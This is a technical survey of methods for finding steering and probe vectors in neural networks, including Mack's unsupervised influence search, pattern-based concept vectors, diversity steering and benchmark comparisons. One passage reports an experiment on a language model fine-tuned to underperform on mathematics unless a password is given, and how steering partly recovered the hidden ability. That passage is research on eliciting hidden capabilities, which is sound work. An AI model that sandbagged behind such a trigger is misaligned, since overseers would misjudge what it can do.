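The objectives so far compare v with encodings from a single layer, so they can favour a direction that has little or no effect on later layers. We can instead add v to an encoding, run the remaining layers, and measure how far the activations in a later layer move. Maximising this distance requires no labels and gives a direction to which the network is sensitive, but the analyst then has to work out which concept, if any, the direction represents.

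### The linear case

If the layers in between are linear, adding v to an encoding moves the later activations by Av, where A is a fixed matrix. The objective is ‖Av‖², and the unit vector that maximises it is the right singular vector of A with the largest singular value, which is the direction that A stretches most. Since ‖Av‖² = v·AᵀAv, this is the same as the squared-projection problem, except that the matrix comes from the network's weights instead of labelled examples.

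Suppose A triples the first entry of a vector and leaves the second unchanged, so A = diag(3, 1). At v = (a, b), the gradient of ‖Av‖² is (18a, 2b). The generalised power method replaces v with the normalised gradient at each step. If v starts 45 degrees from the first axis, the first step brings it to 6.3 degrees and the second to 0.7.

A real network is approximately linear only for short pushes, where the Jacobian takes the place of A. The Jacobian contains the rate at which each later activation changes with each entry of the encoding, and it varies with the encoding.

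### Mack's objective

Mack (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, runs the search through the actual, nonlinear layers. He adds a vector of fixed length R to the encoding of every token at an early layer. If z(Rv) is a token's activation at a later layer after this push, and z(0) is its activation without it, the objective is

sum over prompts of (sum over tokens of ‖z(Rv) − z(0)‖ᵖ)^(1/q).

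With p = 2 and q = 1, this is the total squared distance. With p = 4, large changes get more weight, so the search tends to concentrate on a few tokens. Mack typically pushes at layer 8 and measures the effect eight layers before the end.

He maximizes this objective with AMSGrad, a variant of Adam that prevents the denominator in each entry's update from shrinking. Ordinary Adam sometimes oscillated when R was large. Each step moves the vector along a tangent to the sphere of radius R, and he then returns it to the sphere.

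In a comment on the post, Mack describes trying a shortcut with p = 2 and q = 1. He computed the first few eigenvectors of the objective's second-derivative matrix near zero, which for these settings are the top singular vectors of the Jacobians for all the tokens stacked together. He found that these linear solutions had no interesting effect at any length, although he tried them on only one prompt with one small model.

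### How the length R changes the answer

The linear answer can miss an influential direction. Suppose, for example, that adding (a, b) to an encoding changes two later activations by 2a and b³. The Jacobian at zero is diag(2, 0), so the second axis appears to have no influence. But for a push of length R, the squared distance is 4R² along the first axis and R⁶ along the second, so the second axis has more influence once R is greater than about 1.4.

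| R | Squared distance, first axis | Squared distance, second axis | Starting angles that lead to the second axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | Only 90° |
| 1.2 | 5.8 | 3.0 | Above 64° |
| 2 | 16 | 64 | Above 33° |
| 4 | 64 | 4,096 | Above 16° |

The last column applies to small steps and a start between 0 and 90 degrees. An ascent from 45 degrees ends on the first axis when R is 1 and on the second when R is 2. At R = 2 both axes are local maxima, so the endpoint also depends on the starting point. Mack uses this by running the search from many random starts, hoping that different stationary points correspond to different behaviours.

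In his experiments, short vectors had no meaningful effect and long ones produced gibberish, but for most prompts an intermediate length produced fluent text that differed from the model's usual answer. *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a replication on a Llama model with about one billion parameters, used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the output was comprehensible. Coherence began to fall once R was above 0.55, and by about 0.9 most of the output was nonsense. We can't carry these numbers over to another model or layer, because the same R has a much weaker effect where encodings are longer.

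The replication also measured how much the outputs differed from one another. This measure fell at large R, apparently because the model repeated itself and repetitive texts scored as similar. A comment on Mack's post reports that the R with the most varied outputs was a decent choice for this model.

#### Random vectors of the same length

Mack found no such middle range for random vectors. At the lengths where his optimised vectors worked, random ones mostly reworded the usual answer or left it unchanged. This was his impression from reading outputs, not a measured comparison.

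The linear case suggests why random vectors are weak. Suppose ten directions in a layer of 4,096 units have a singular value of 30 and all the others have a singular value of 1. A random unit vector then moves the later activations by about 1.8, while the best unit vector moves them by 30. A longer random vector could match that distance, but most of its length would lie along directions that have little effect on the later activations. Mack suggests that trained networks damp most small disturbances, so a direction whose effect survives many layers is probably one the network uses.

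#### Which pushes have equal length?

Mack argues that a vector with an unusually large effect for its length must be important, even if no ordinary input moves the encodings in its direction. A reader objected that such a vector may only show how the network could be made to behave, not how it normally works. Another suggested whitening the encodings before fixing how far to move them.

Whitening can change which direction has the largest effect. Let A be diag(3, 1) again, and suppose the encodings are uncorrelated, with a standard deviation of 1 along the first axis and 4 along the second. A push of one standard deviation moves the later activations by 3 if it is along the first axis and by 4 if it is along the second, so the second axis now has the larger effect. Whitening makes sense for an analyst who wants to know which of the network's normal variations matter most. It could hinder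 a search for behaviour that ordinary inputs don't trigger, because it penalises rarely used directions.

### Perpendicular vectors with the same effect

To find several vectors, Mack runs the search repeatedly and requires each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones. In the linear case, this gives the singular vectors in order, and their effects are perpendicular too. But perpendicular vectors that aren't singular vectors can have similar effects. For example, the matrix diag(3, 1) turns (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.8.

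In an extreme example, *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* starts from a vector found with Mack's method that makes a model write code, then searches for perpendicular vectors with similar effects. The squared cosines of 800 perpendicular vectors with any one direction add up to at most 1, so their root-mean-square cosine with it is at most about 0.035. Either a very small component along some shared direction is enough to trigger code, or the network responds to many different directions in the same way.

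Mack checked the later activations in one of his runs. The changes caused by two perpendicular vectors with similar effects had a cosine similarity of 0.52, compared with an average of 0.25 over all pairs in the run. He suggested penalising similarity between these later changes instead of requiring the vectors to be perpendicular.

### Larger steps and many vectors at once

Mack's follow-up method, deep causal transcoding, approximates the layers in between with a much simpler network. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025), which uses the method as a baseline, gives the approximation for a push x as

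sum over k of αₖ (exp(vₖ·x) − 1) uₖ.

Each vₖ is a unit vector in the earlier layer, and uₖ is the unit vector along which vₖ moves the later activations. The nonnegative numbers αₖ set the strength of each effect. The exponential distinguishes v from −v, unlike ‖Av‖², which is the same for both.

Let Δ(Rv) be the change in the later activations, averaged over tokens and prompts. The search tries to make each u·Δ(Rv) large, and repeats three operations:

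1. Make the vectors v perpendicular to one another.
2. Compute the gradient of u·Δ(Rv) with respect to both u and v, for every pair.
3. Replace u and v with their gradients, scaled to length 1.

The gradient with respect to u is Δ(Rv), so u becomes the direction in which v has just moved the later activations. The vectors may not stay perpendicular, because this replacement comes after the first operation has made them so. Each replacement is in effect a very large step, as in the generalised power method. That method is guaranteed to increase a convex objective, but the guarantee doesn't apply to a general network.

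The search usually converged in about ten rounds, whereas the original method needed 100 to 1,000 AMSGrad steps. With 512 vectors, ten rounds require 5,120 backward passes, which compute gradients. A full Jacobian for a layer with 4,096 units requires 4,096 passes, so the nonlinear search takes only slightly more computation than the linear one.

The follow-up also changes the objective. The original method adds up the sizes of the changes in later activations across prompts, while the follow-up averages the changes before measuring their size. A vector that moves the later activations in opposite directions on two prompts therefore gets a high score from the original method and almost none from the follow-up. Averaging should favour vectors with a consistent effect, though Mack hadn't compared the two methods systematically.

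#### Does the nonlinear part help?

Mack compared this exponential method with a linear version, which uses the singular vectors of the averaged Jacobian, and a quadratic version, which uses second derivatives. He ran each on 2 to 16 prompts, chose its best vector on a set of 32 prompts that included the original ones, and measured how far that vector shifted a model's choice between two opening words on 100 held-out prompts. The exponential method did best at every sample size, and the exact singular vectors did worst. They did worse than an approximation that takes less compute and uses 32 random combinations of the later activations.

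Mack's explanation is that singular vectors are always perpendicular, while the directions a network uses probably aren't. He counts the success of the lower-compute approximation as further support, but the steering vectors it gives are perpendicular too, so perpendicularity can't explain why they did better than the exact ones. The comparison also covers only one behaviour in one model.

Another experiment used a language model fine-tuned to answer mathematics questions badly unless the prompt contained a password. Its accuracy was 3 per cent without the password and 65 per cent with it. Mack ran the search on eight questions, then used 32 others to choose the best vector. Adding this vector raised accuracy to 23 per cent on 100 new questions without the password. The search used no labels, but choosing the best vector required knowing the correct answers.

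#### Calibrating the length

The follow-up also calculates R instead of finding it by trial and error. It draws random unit vectors and solves for the R at which the nonlinear part of their effect reaches a chosen level, λ. If R is too small, the search mostly reflects the Jacobian, and if it is too large, unstable higher-order effects dominate. Mack found that λ = 0.5 worked across several models when the two layers were ten apart.

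The calculation didn't always give a useful length for steering. In one modified Mistral model it gave R = 0.21, which had no meaningful effect on the output, so the experiment used 0.84 instead. It is probably best to treat the calculated length as a starting point and check the model's output at a few nearby lengths.

### Cosine distance in the later layer

A reader of Mack's original post suggested maximising the cosine distance, 1 − cos(z(Rv), z(0)), so that there would be less incentive for R to grow. That isn't much of a concern when R is fixed, but the change would still affect which vector wins. For a small change δ in a later activation z, the cosine distance is approximately

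‖δ⊥‖² / (2‖z‖²),

where δ⊥ is the part of δ perpendicular to z. A vector gains nothing by making the later activations longer, and tokens with long activations no longer dominate the sum. The cosine distance is also at most 2 for each token, so a few enormous changes can't outweigh everything else. The disadvantage is that the search will miss a concept that the network represents by the length of an activation. The reader proposed this without testing it.

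### Influence or a stated target

The most influential direction may be unrelated to the analyst's concept. With A = diag(3, 1), the influence search always returns the first axis. But to increase the second later-layer activation without changing the first, the analyst needs a vector along the second axis, which has the least influence.

When Mack ran his original method on a single arithmetic prompt with a small Qwen model, he found by reading the outputs that 7 of the 32 vectors made the model write out its reasoning before answering. One of those 7 raised accuracy on similar problems from 11 to 63 per cent. In a larger model, most of the 32 vectors from another prompt only made the model rephrase its usual answer.

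*Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* searches more broadly by training small changes to a model's weights that push its output probabilities away from their usual values. Of 20 such changes, five corresponded to a single interpretable vector, which could be recovered as a mean difference in activations. A single direction therefore may not be able to reproduce a large change in output.

In a supervised search, the target is chosen in advance. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* optimises a vector on one example to raise or lower the probability of a given piece of text. The gradient still passes through the later layers, but the objective depends only on the probability of that text.

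#### Concept vectors in diffusion models

Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025), in *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, apply a supervised search to image generation. A diffusion model starts from random noise and repeatedly predicts and removes some of it until a picture remains. To find a vector for "a red triangle behind a green square", they take pictures of that scene, add noise ε, and minimise the average of

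‖ε − predicted noise with v added‖².

The model's weights stay fixed, so only changes to v can improve the prediction. The method doesn't require non-examples, because the prompt provides the contrast. If the prompt mentions a triangle without its colour, v has to supply "red". The loss also determines the length of v, so the search doesn't have to be restricted to a sphere.

The researchers tried adding v either to the encoding of the prompt or to the narrowest layer of the network that predicts the noise. They had trained their models on pictures of two overlapping coloured shapes, with all 54 combinations equally common. Adding v to the prompt's encoding produced the right combination more than 90 per cent of the time. When they added v to the narrow layer, accuracy fell as the target differed from the prompt in more respects. Whether the same objective succeeds can therefore depend on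 the layer where v is added.

The vectors could also produce some scenes that prompts could not. When the training pictures contained no squares in front, prompting for one failed, but adding a vector to the prompt's encoding produced the target more than half the time. The pictures used to find v did show the target, so the search used information that was missing from the model's training data. Vectors were less successful when the training captions left out attributes, and average accuracy was below 30 per cent when the captions included fewer than two of the four.

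### Optimising several vectors together

To make a language model's answers more varied, two recent methods find a different steering vector for each of several answers written in parallel. Both measure distance at the layer where they add the vectors, so unlike Mack's method, they don't check whether the later layers preserve the differences.

Tran Ho Khanh, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Diverse Reasoning by Riemannian Activation Steering*, put the current encodings of the answers in the columns of a matrix H and the steering vectors in the columns of V. They maximise

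log det(I + (H + V)ᵀ(H + V)),

with a fixed length for each steering vector. The determinant is the sum of the squared volumes spanned by every subset of the steered encodings, counting 1 for the empty subset. It is large when the encodings are long and point in different directions. The search updates one vector at a time, moving it along a great circle of its own sphere.

The paper's formula for the step size guarantees that the search approaches a stationary point, but it makes the steps tiny when the encodings are long. The step size is less than 1/(4‖H‖²), where ‖H‖² is the sum of the squared lengths of the encodings, and the gradient for one vector is never longer than 1. For eight encodings of length 100 in a layer of 1,536 units, the 20 rounds used in the experiments would turn each vector by less than 0.02 degrees at the smaller of the two strengths tested. Each vector would still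 point almost exactly in its starting direction, from the average encoding towards its own encoding.

The gains in the experiments were also small and uneven. On 500 mathematics problems, the share with at least one correct answer rose from 51.4 to 54.2 per cent in one setting and fell from 84.6 to 83.8 in another. All the runs used the same random seed, so differences of this size may be noise.

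*Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering* (Zhu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) also requires the steering vectors to be perpendicular and equally long. It replaces the long search with one large step at every token, which starts from random vectors perpendicular to all the encodings and moves them towards H. A formula sets the step size. In the paper's tests, this method came within about 2 per cent of the value from a full search in about 3 per cent of the time.

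The steering vectors can be much longer than the encodings they change. Their squared length is C times the square of H's largest singular value, so for 20 nearly parallel encodings and C = 0.5, each vector is about three times as long as its encoding.

The effects were correspondingly large when models wrote tests for computer programs. At the highest sampling temperature, the setting with the most randomness, a Gemma model's tests covered 35 per cent of program lines, up from 5 per cent, while the share of tests with valid syntax fell from 90 to 80 per cent. With a Qwen model, coverage rose from 60 to 91 per cent, and the share with valid syntax rose from 18 to 72 per cent. More variety alone wouldn't explain that increase in valid syntax, so the vectors must also have changed how the Qwen model wrote its answers.

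A reader of Mack's post proposed a joint objective that rewards distance between the later-layer activations produced by different vectors and penalises moving far from the unsteered activations. Without the penalty, the easiest solution might be for each vector to produce a different kind of gibberish.

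## Which vector detects the concept best, and which changes the model best?

The vector that detects a concept best often differs from the one that changes the model best. A probe has to cancel out everything else that varies in the encoding, while a steering vector has to move the encoding in a way that later layers process as more of the concept.

### Filters and patterns

Suppose a layer has two units with outputs x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where s is the strength of the concept and n is something unrelated, such as the brightness of a photograph. Subtracting the second output from the first gives s exactly, so (1, −1) is a perfect probe. But increasing s changes only x₁, so it moves the encoding along (1, 0), which is 45 degrees from the probe.

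The vector (1, −1) is a filter, which extracts the signal while cancelling noise, and (1, 0) is a pattern, which describes how the signal enters the encoding. The second unit contains no information about the concept, but the filter gives it as much weight as the first because that unit contains the noise to be cancelled.

The pattern is poor at detecting the concept, and the filter is poor at changing it. Suppose s is 1 for examples and 0 for non-examples, and n is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3. The projection onto the pattern is then s + n, and a random example scores higher than a random non-example only 59 per cent of the time. Adding the filter to an encoding raises x₁ by 1 and lowers x₂ by 1. This is equivalent to raising s by 2 and lowering n by 1, so it also alters the brightness.

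The angle between the two vectors depends on how much noise the units share. If each unit also has noise of its own, with the same variance as n, then x₂ measures n less accurately, and the best filter becomes (2, −1), 26.6 degrees from the pattern.

For a yes-or-no concept, the pattern is the mean difference, and the corresponding filter is Fisher's discriminant. We can also get the pattern by multiplying the best filter by the covariance matrix of the encodings. In the first example, this turns (1, −1) into a multiple of (1, 0).

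The filter may still be better for steering. If later layers measure the concept by computing x₁ − x₂, a push of length 1 along the filter raises that value by 1.41, while the same push along the pattern raises it by 1. The pattern describes how inputs change encodings, but the effect of steering depends on how later layers use those encodings, so only an experiment can show which vector works better in a given network.

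### Pattern-based concept vectors

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) propose using the pattern as the concept vector in *Navigating Neural Space*. They use linear regression to predict each unit's output from the concept label, then collect the slopes into a vector. With yes-or-no labels, this vector is the mean difference, but the regression also works for graded labels, such as image brightness.

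They tested the vectors on three image networks. As in Dreyer and colleagues' experiment, they added timestamps to photographs (here of skin lesions) and brightened X-rays of hands, then used the changes in the encodings as the true direction. They also generated cartoon birds with interchangeable parts. At all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG-16 network, the pattern was again closer to the true direction than a support vector machine's weights. The weights were better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it, as we would expect from a filter.

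The next test used Kim and colleagues' TCAV score, the share of images for which moving along the concept vector would raise the class score. In the bird pictures, each of the ten classes had one defining part, and the other parts varied at random. A network could recognise a class only by its defining part, so the score should be far from one half. Pattern vectors gave the most extreme possible scores in all three networks. Vectors from four types of linear classifier did so only in ResNet-18.

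Pahde and colleagues also used the vectors to remove a network's reliance on an artificial feature. They trained the network further with a penalty on how strongly its output responded to movement along the vector. The table shows VGG-16's accuracy afterwards, on clean images and on images that all contained the feature.

| Vector in the penalty | X-rays, clean | X-rays, brightened | Skin, clean | Skin, with timestamp |
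|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 78% | 50% | 82% | 28% |
| Lasso regression | 77% | 55% | 82% | 30% |
| Logistic regression | 72% | 63% | 82% | 37% |
| Ridge regression | 71% | 61% | 82% | 31% |
| Support vector machine | 69% | 70% | 81% | 36% |
| Pattern | 78% | 75% | 80% | 69% |

The largest gain was on the skin images, where the pattern raised accuracy from 28 to 69 per cent and no classifier raised it above 37. Results in the other networks were less uniform. In ResNet-18, the pattern reached 67 per cent on brightened X-rays, while logistic regression reached 74. The pattern was again the best on skin images with a timestamp, at 73 per cent, but accuracy on clean skin images fell from 84 to 76 per cent.

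These experiments favour the mean difference for locating a feature that the experimenters added. Pahde and colleagues recommend classifier weights for deciding whether a concept is present.

### Comparing directions at an equal side effect

A poor steering direction can change a model's behaviour more than a good one if it is applied more strongly. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compare directions at strengths that disturb unrelated text equally. They measure this disturbance as the average change that steering causes in a language model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia.

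The directions come from the regularised family, which runs from the probing direction at small λ to the mean difference at large λ. As before, τ is the average within-group variance per dimension.

The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For truthfulness, the steering effect is the change in how much more likely the model is to give the true answer to a question than the most likely false one. For sentiment, the prompt is the start of a restaurant or business review followed by "Overall, the experience was". The effect is the change in the log odds of a positive next word, such as "great", against a negative one, such as "terrible".

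Probing worked best with λ near τ. A random held-out example of the concept then had a higher projection onto the vector than a random non-example 96 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 per cent for the mean difference. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the vector is much closer to the mean difference.

Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were. They counted every direction within one standard error of the highest score as one of the best, so the two ranges could overlap, and did in four of the 59. The exception was an early layer of Llama where the mean difference didn't make the model more truthful. The combinations share three models and two data sets, so they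 aren't 60 independent tests, but the consistency across layers is still strong evidence.

#### Matching the texts

In the main experiment, Sadeghi and Becker estimated the sentiment directions from the first 120 words of each review, but steered the model on only 24 words and the closing phrase. They ran a second version that used the same short text for estimation and steering. They also matched the texts for truthfulness. The table gives each steering effect as a multiple of the mean difference's effect. They chose the "best direction" on one set of held-out texts and measured it on another.

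| Concept and model | λ = τ, original texts | λ = τ, matched | Best direction, original texts | Best direction, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

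With the original texts, an intermediate direction steered sentiment 27 to 56 per cent more strongly than the mean difference. With matched texts, this gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31 per cent in Qwen. The 1.87 for truthfulness in Gemma may not reflect a large gain, because the mean difference had lost two thirds of its effect there. In all six matched comparisons, the best steering direction was still closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. That ordering is more reliable than any particular intermediate direction.

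#### Why the best probe steers weakly

Sadeghi and Becker explain most of the steering results with a simple approximation. Suppose only the part of a push along the mean difference m affects the behaviour. Then, for a unit vector w,

effect of w / effect of m ≈ (strength allowed for w / strength allowed for m) × cos(w, m).

The allowed strength is the one that produces the fixed side effect. Near the probing end of the family, the cosine is only 0.25 to 0.46. These directions disturb neutral text less than the mean difference does, so their allowed strength is 1.3 to 1.5 times as high, but this doesn't make up for the low cosine.

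The same formula shows how an intermediate direction can change the model more than the mean difference does. If the direction stays close to m but disturbs neutral text less, it can be applied more strongly, and the extra strength outweighs the small loss in cosine. For sentiment in Qwen at λ = 100τ, the formula predicts 1.19 times the effect of the mean difference, but the measured effect was 1.51 times as large, so the part of the vector perpendicular to m must also have helped.

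In all six cases, the predicted effects follow the same shape along the family as the measured effects, with correlations of 0.91 to 1.00. However, the side-effect measure covers only the next token after neutral sentences, so two directions that score equally on it could still damage a long answer by different amounts.

#### A concept for which the probe steers well

In another experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards answering "I don't know". They estimated the directions from questions that a model could or couldn't answer correctly in six attempts, and counted how many more of the model's inconsistent wrong answers turned into "I don't know".

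The mean difference raised this share by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The direction chosen for probing raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points. So a good probe can also be a good steering vector, and the low score for truthfulness doesn't hold for every concept.

### How far apart are a classifier and the mean difference?

Two estimators that differ greatly in theory can give almost the same vector on real data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) trained logistic classifiers on encodings of compassionate and dismissive answers, and of honest and dishonest ones. They compared the classifiers' weights with the mean difference at every layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model.

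| Concept and model | Average cosine | Equivalent angle |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion, Llama | 0.99 | 8° |
| Compassion, Qwen | 0.98 | 11° |
| Honesty, Llama | 0.94 | 20° |
| Honesty, Qwen | 0.80 | 37° |

The choice between the two estimators hardly matters for compassion, but it might for honesty in Qwen, because their vectors are 37 degrees apart. Herbster and colleagues attribute this larger angle to more overlap between the honest and dishonest encodings, which forces the classifier to rotate its boundary to reduce mistakes.

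These cosines are much higher than those near the probing end of Sadeghi and Becker's family. Part of the gap could come from the penalty on the length of the classifiers' weights, which moves a logistic classifier towards the mean difference, or from averaging each encoding over a whole answer, which removes some noise. We therefore can't infer much about an estimator's angle to the mean difference from its name alone.

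Herbster and colleagues suggest that logistic regression may be preferable when the groups overlap, because it finds the direction that separates them best. That is a good reason to use it as a probe, but a weaker reason to steer with it, given Sadeghi and Becker's results. Herbster and colleagues didn't compare the two vectors' steering effects, though adding their classifier vector to every token raised Llama's honesty score from 24 to 75 out of 100 under a prompt that told the model to deceive. The score was 93 under an honest prompt.

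### A test on 500 concepts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". It used 144 short texts for each concept, half of them examples of the concept, and ran the tests at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models.

In the steering test, the model answered everyday instructions, and another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero. For each concept, each method used the steering strength that had scored best on a separate set of instructions.

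| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The mean difference and the linear probe detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high for steering. This agrees with Sadeghi and Becker's finding on a much wider range of concepts. Both vectors still steered poorly, and asking the model for the concept in a prompt worked far better than adding any vector.

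ReFT-r1 and the supervised steering vector are trained differently from the probe. For each, gradient descent adjusts a vector so that adding it to the encodings makes the model more likely to produce the example texts. ReFT-r1 also learns to detect the concept. Its vector has length 1 and is scaled during training by an amount that depends on how strongly ReFT-r1 detects the concept in the text. The supervised steering vector can have any length, and the same vector is added at every token without scaling.

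ReFT-r1 had the highest steering score of any single vector, and the supervised steering vector had the lowest. Both were trained on the model's output, so this kind of training can help a lot, but the result depends on the rest of the training setup. Better detection doesn't explain ReFT-r1's advantage. At layer 31 of the larger model, its steering score was 0.401 against 0.158 for the mean difference, although it detected concepts less well, with an AUROC of 0.869 against 0.921.

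#### Why the mean difference looks like a better probe here

The mean difference was a much worse probe than the covariance-adjusted direction in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, but it did as well as a trained classifier in Wu and colleagues' test. One likely reason is that the concepts in the second test were easier to detect. A classifier that used only word counts reached 0.914 there. When a few words are enough to identify a concept, there may be little noise for the covariance adjustment to remove.

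The position of the encoding matters too. Wu and colleagues score every token and combine the scores, whereas Sadeghi and Becker use the last token. When Sadeghi and Becker applied their last-token directions to every token and kept the highest score, the AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.10. An analyst should therefore estimate a probe at the same positions where it will be used. Wu and colleagues did so, estimating their directions from all the tokens, so this drop doesn't imply that their scores are too low.

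### When a single direction steers unreliably

A vector with a good average effect can still push some answers the wrong way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* looks for signs of this in the training encodings. For each of 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, it computes a vector as the mean difference between 250 pairs of answers encoded by a Llama 2 model, then tests the vector on 500 other questions.

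Steering worked better when the paired differences pointed in similar directions, as Braun and colleagues also reported, and it backfired on fewer questions. For the six least steerable behaviours, the differences pointed in scattered directions, and some were perpendicular to their average.

The separation of the two groups along the mean difference also predicted success. The thesis measures this separation with d′, the gap between the groups' average projections divided by the standard deviation within a group. If the projections are normally distributed and d′ is 1, a random example from the group with the higher average has a higher projection than a random example from the other group 76 per cent of the time. If d′ is 2, this happens 92 per cent of the time.

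The relevant separation is the one along the vector used for steering. Two groups can overlap heavily along the mean difference even when a classifier separates them well in another direction, as in the example with shared noise. A trained probe's high score is therefore not enough reason to expect the mean difference to steer well.

Sadeghi and Becker's measurements at different layers support the same conclusion. The table shows their results for truthfulness in Llama, where the level of side effects differs from layer to layer.

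| Layer (of 32) | AUROC of the best probe | Steering effect of the mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 |
| 18 | 0.952 | 0.117 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 |

The probe detected truthfulness almost equally well at all four layers, but steering the model by moving the encoding along the mean difference had almost no effect on its answer at layer 28. An analyst who chose a layer by its probe score could easily choose one where steering fails.

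Collecting more data may not improve steering. For most of the 36 behaviours, the vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from all 500. The 150 pairs are among the 500, which raises the cosine, but sampling noise still seems too small to explain why some behaviours are hard to steer.

Changing the prompts used to collect the pairs didn't solve the problem either. The thesis tried seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or a given answer. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed similarly overall and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. The thesis attributes this to a single direction being a poor approximation to how the model represents some behaviours. The evidence fits that explanation, but it comes from one model, and correlations can't rule out other causes.

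### Changing the angle and the length

Adding a vector to an encoding changes both its direction and its length, by amounts that depend on the encoding's original length. Suppose an encoding of length 10 is perpendicular to a unit vector v. Adding 10v turns it by 45 degrees and lengthens it to 14.1. If the encoding had length 100 instead, adding 10v would turn it by only 5.7 degrees and lengthen it to 100.5.

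In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separate the two effects. They first tested whether the information about a concept is in an encoding's direction or its length, using seven language models and four data sets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Linear probes trained on encodings scaled to length 1 were about as accurate as probes trained on the original encodings. Probes trained only on the length did little better than chance. For these concepts, nearly all the information a linear probe can use is in the direction.

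This seems to favour steering by rotation, which turns an encoding towards v and keeps its length. If r is the original length, u is the unit vector along the part of the encoding perpendicular to v, and γ is the cosine we want with v, the new encoding is

βr(γv + √(1 − γ²) u).

Setting β to 1 preserves the length. Changing β changes only the length, so an experiment can vary it while keeping the angle fixed.

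Aparin and Gaintseva tried values of β from 0.9 to 1.2, using the mean difference as v. Changing β had little effect on how strongly the text showed the concept but a large effect on how well the model predicted ordinary text, which they measured with perplexity (lower is better). At γ = 0.7, β = 1.2 gave the lowest perplexity in every test, and allowing the length to grow reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8.

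They hypothesize that a strongly steered encoding of fixed length has less room for other information, and the formula is consistent with this. If an encoding starts out perpendicular to v, turning it until its cosine with v is 0.7, without changing its length, shrinks the perpendicular part to 71 per cent of its original size. With β = 1.2 the perpendicular part is 86 per cent of its original size, and with β = 1.4 it returns to its original size. Ordinary addition also leaves the perpendicular part unchanged, so it would lengthen this encoding by 40 per cent to reach the same angle. The largest β tested worked best, so a larger one might have worked even better.

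Length matters much less in Sadeghi and Becker's main comparison because their pushes are short. They scale each push to the length of the encoding. At a strength of 0.1, an encoding perpendicular to the steering vector turns by 5.7 degrees and grows by only 0.5 per cent. They also tried a rotation that keeps the length fixed. In the four combinations of model and concept where it reached the required side effect, the best steering directions again lay nearer the mean difference than the best probes.

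Under rotation, though, an intermediate direction steered truthfulness more strongly than the mean difference did, by 73 per cent in Llama and 40 per cent in Qwen. The method rotated each encoding by an amount that depended on its angle to the vector. With the intermediate directions, it rotated encodings more on the test questions than on neutral text, which gave those directions an advantage. The gains may therefore come from the rotation rule, not from the directions themselves.

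### Is it worth optimising the vector?

There is a strong case for optimising the direction for detection when the encodings contain shared noise. Accounting for the covariance made Sadeghi and Becker's probes much more accurate than the mean difference. This direction can be computed with a formula, so the improvement doesn't require gradient ascent. It may disappear on easier concepts, such as those of Wu and colleagues.

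How well an optimised vector steers depends on its training objective. Training a vector to separate two groups favours directions that cancel noise, and the resulting probe usually steered worse than the mean difference in both studies. But Zhao and colleagues' classifier made film reviews more joyful than the mean difference did, and the probing direction for "I don't know" steered almost as well as the mean difference in two of three models. The mean difference is a sensible default for steering, but the evidence doesn't show it is the best possible direction.

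The case for training on the model's output is stronger, because this training rewards the change the analyst wants. ReFT-r1 is the best evidence for it here, but the supervised steering vector's low score shows that the same kind of training can also fail. ReFT-r1 also needs gradients through the network for every concept, whereas the mean difference needs only two averages. Its advantage was measured on two Gemma models, and it still did worse than a prompt.

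An analyst can also use one vector to decide when to steer and another to do the steering. Sadeghi and Becker steered models toward answering "I don't know" along the mean difference, but only when a probe flagged the question. They compared this with steering on every question at a strength that lost the same share of correct answers. The share of inconsistent wrong answers that became "I don't know" rose by 29 percentage points in Llama, 25 in Qwen and 17 in Gemma with the probe, compared with 25, 12 and 15 points without it.

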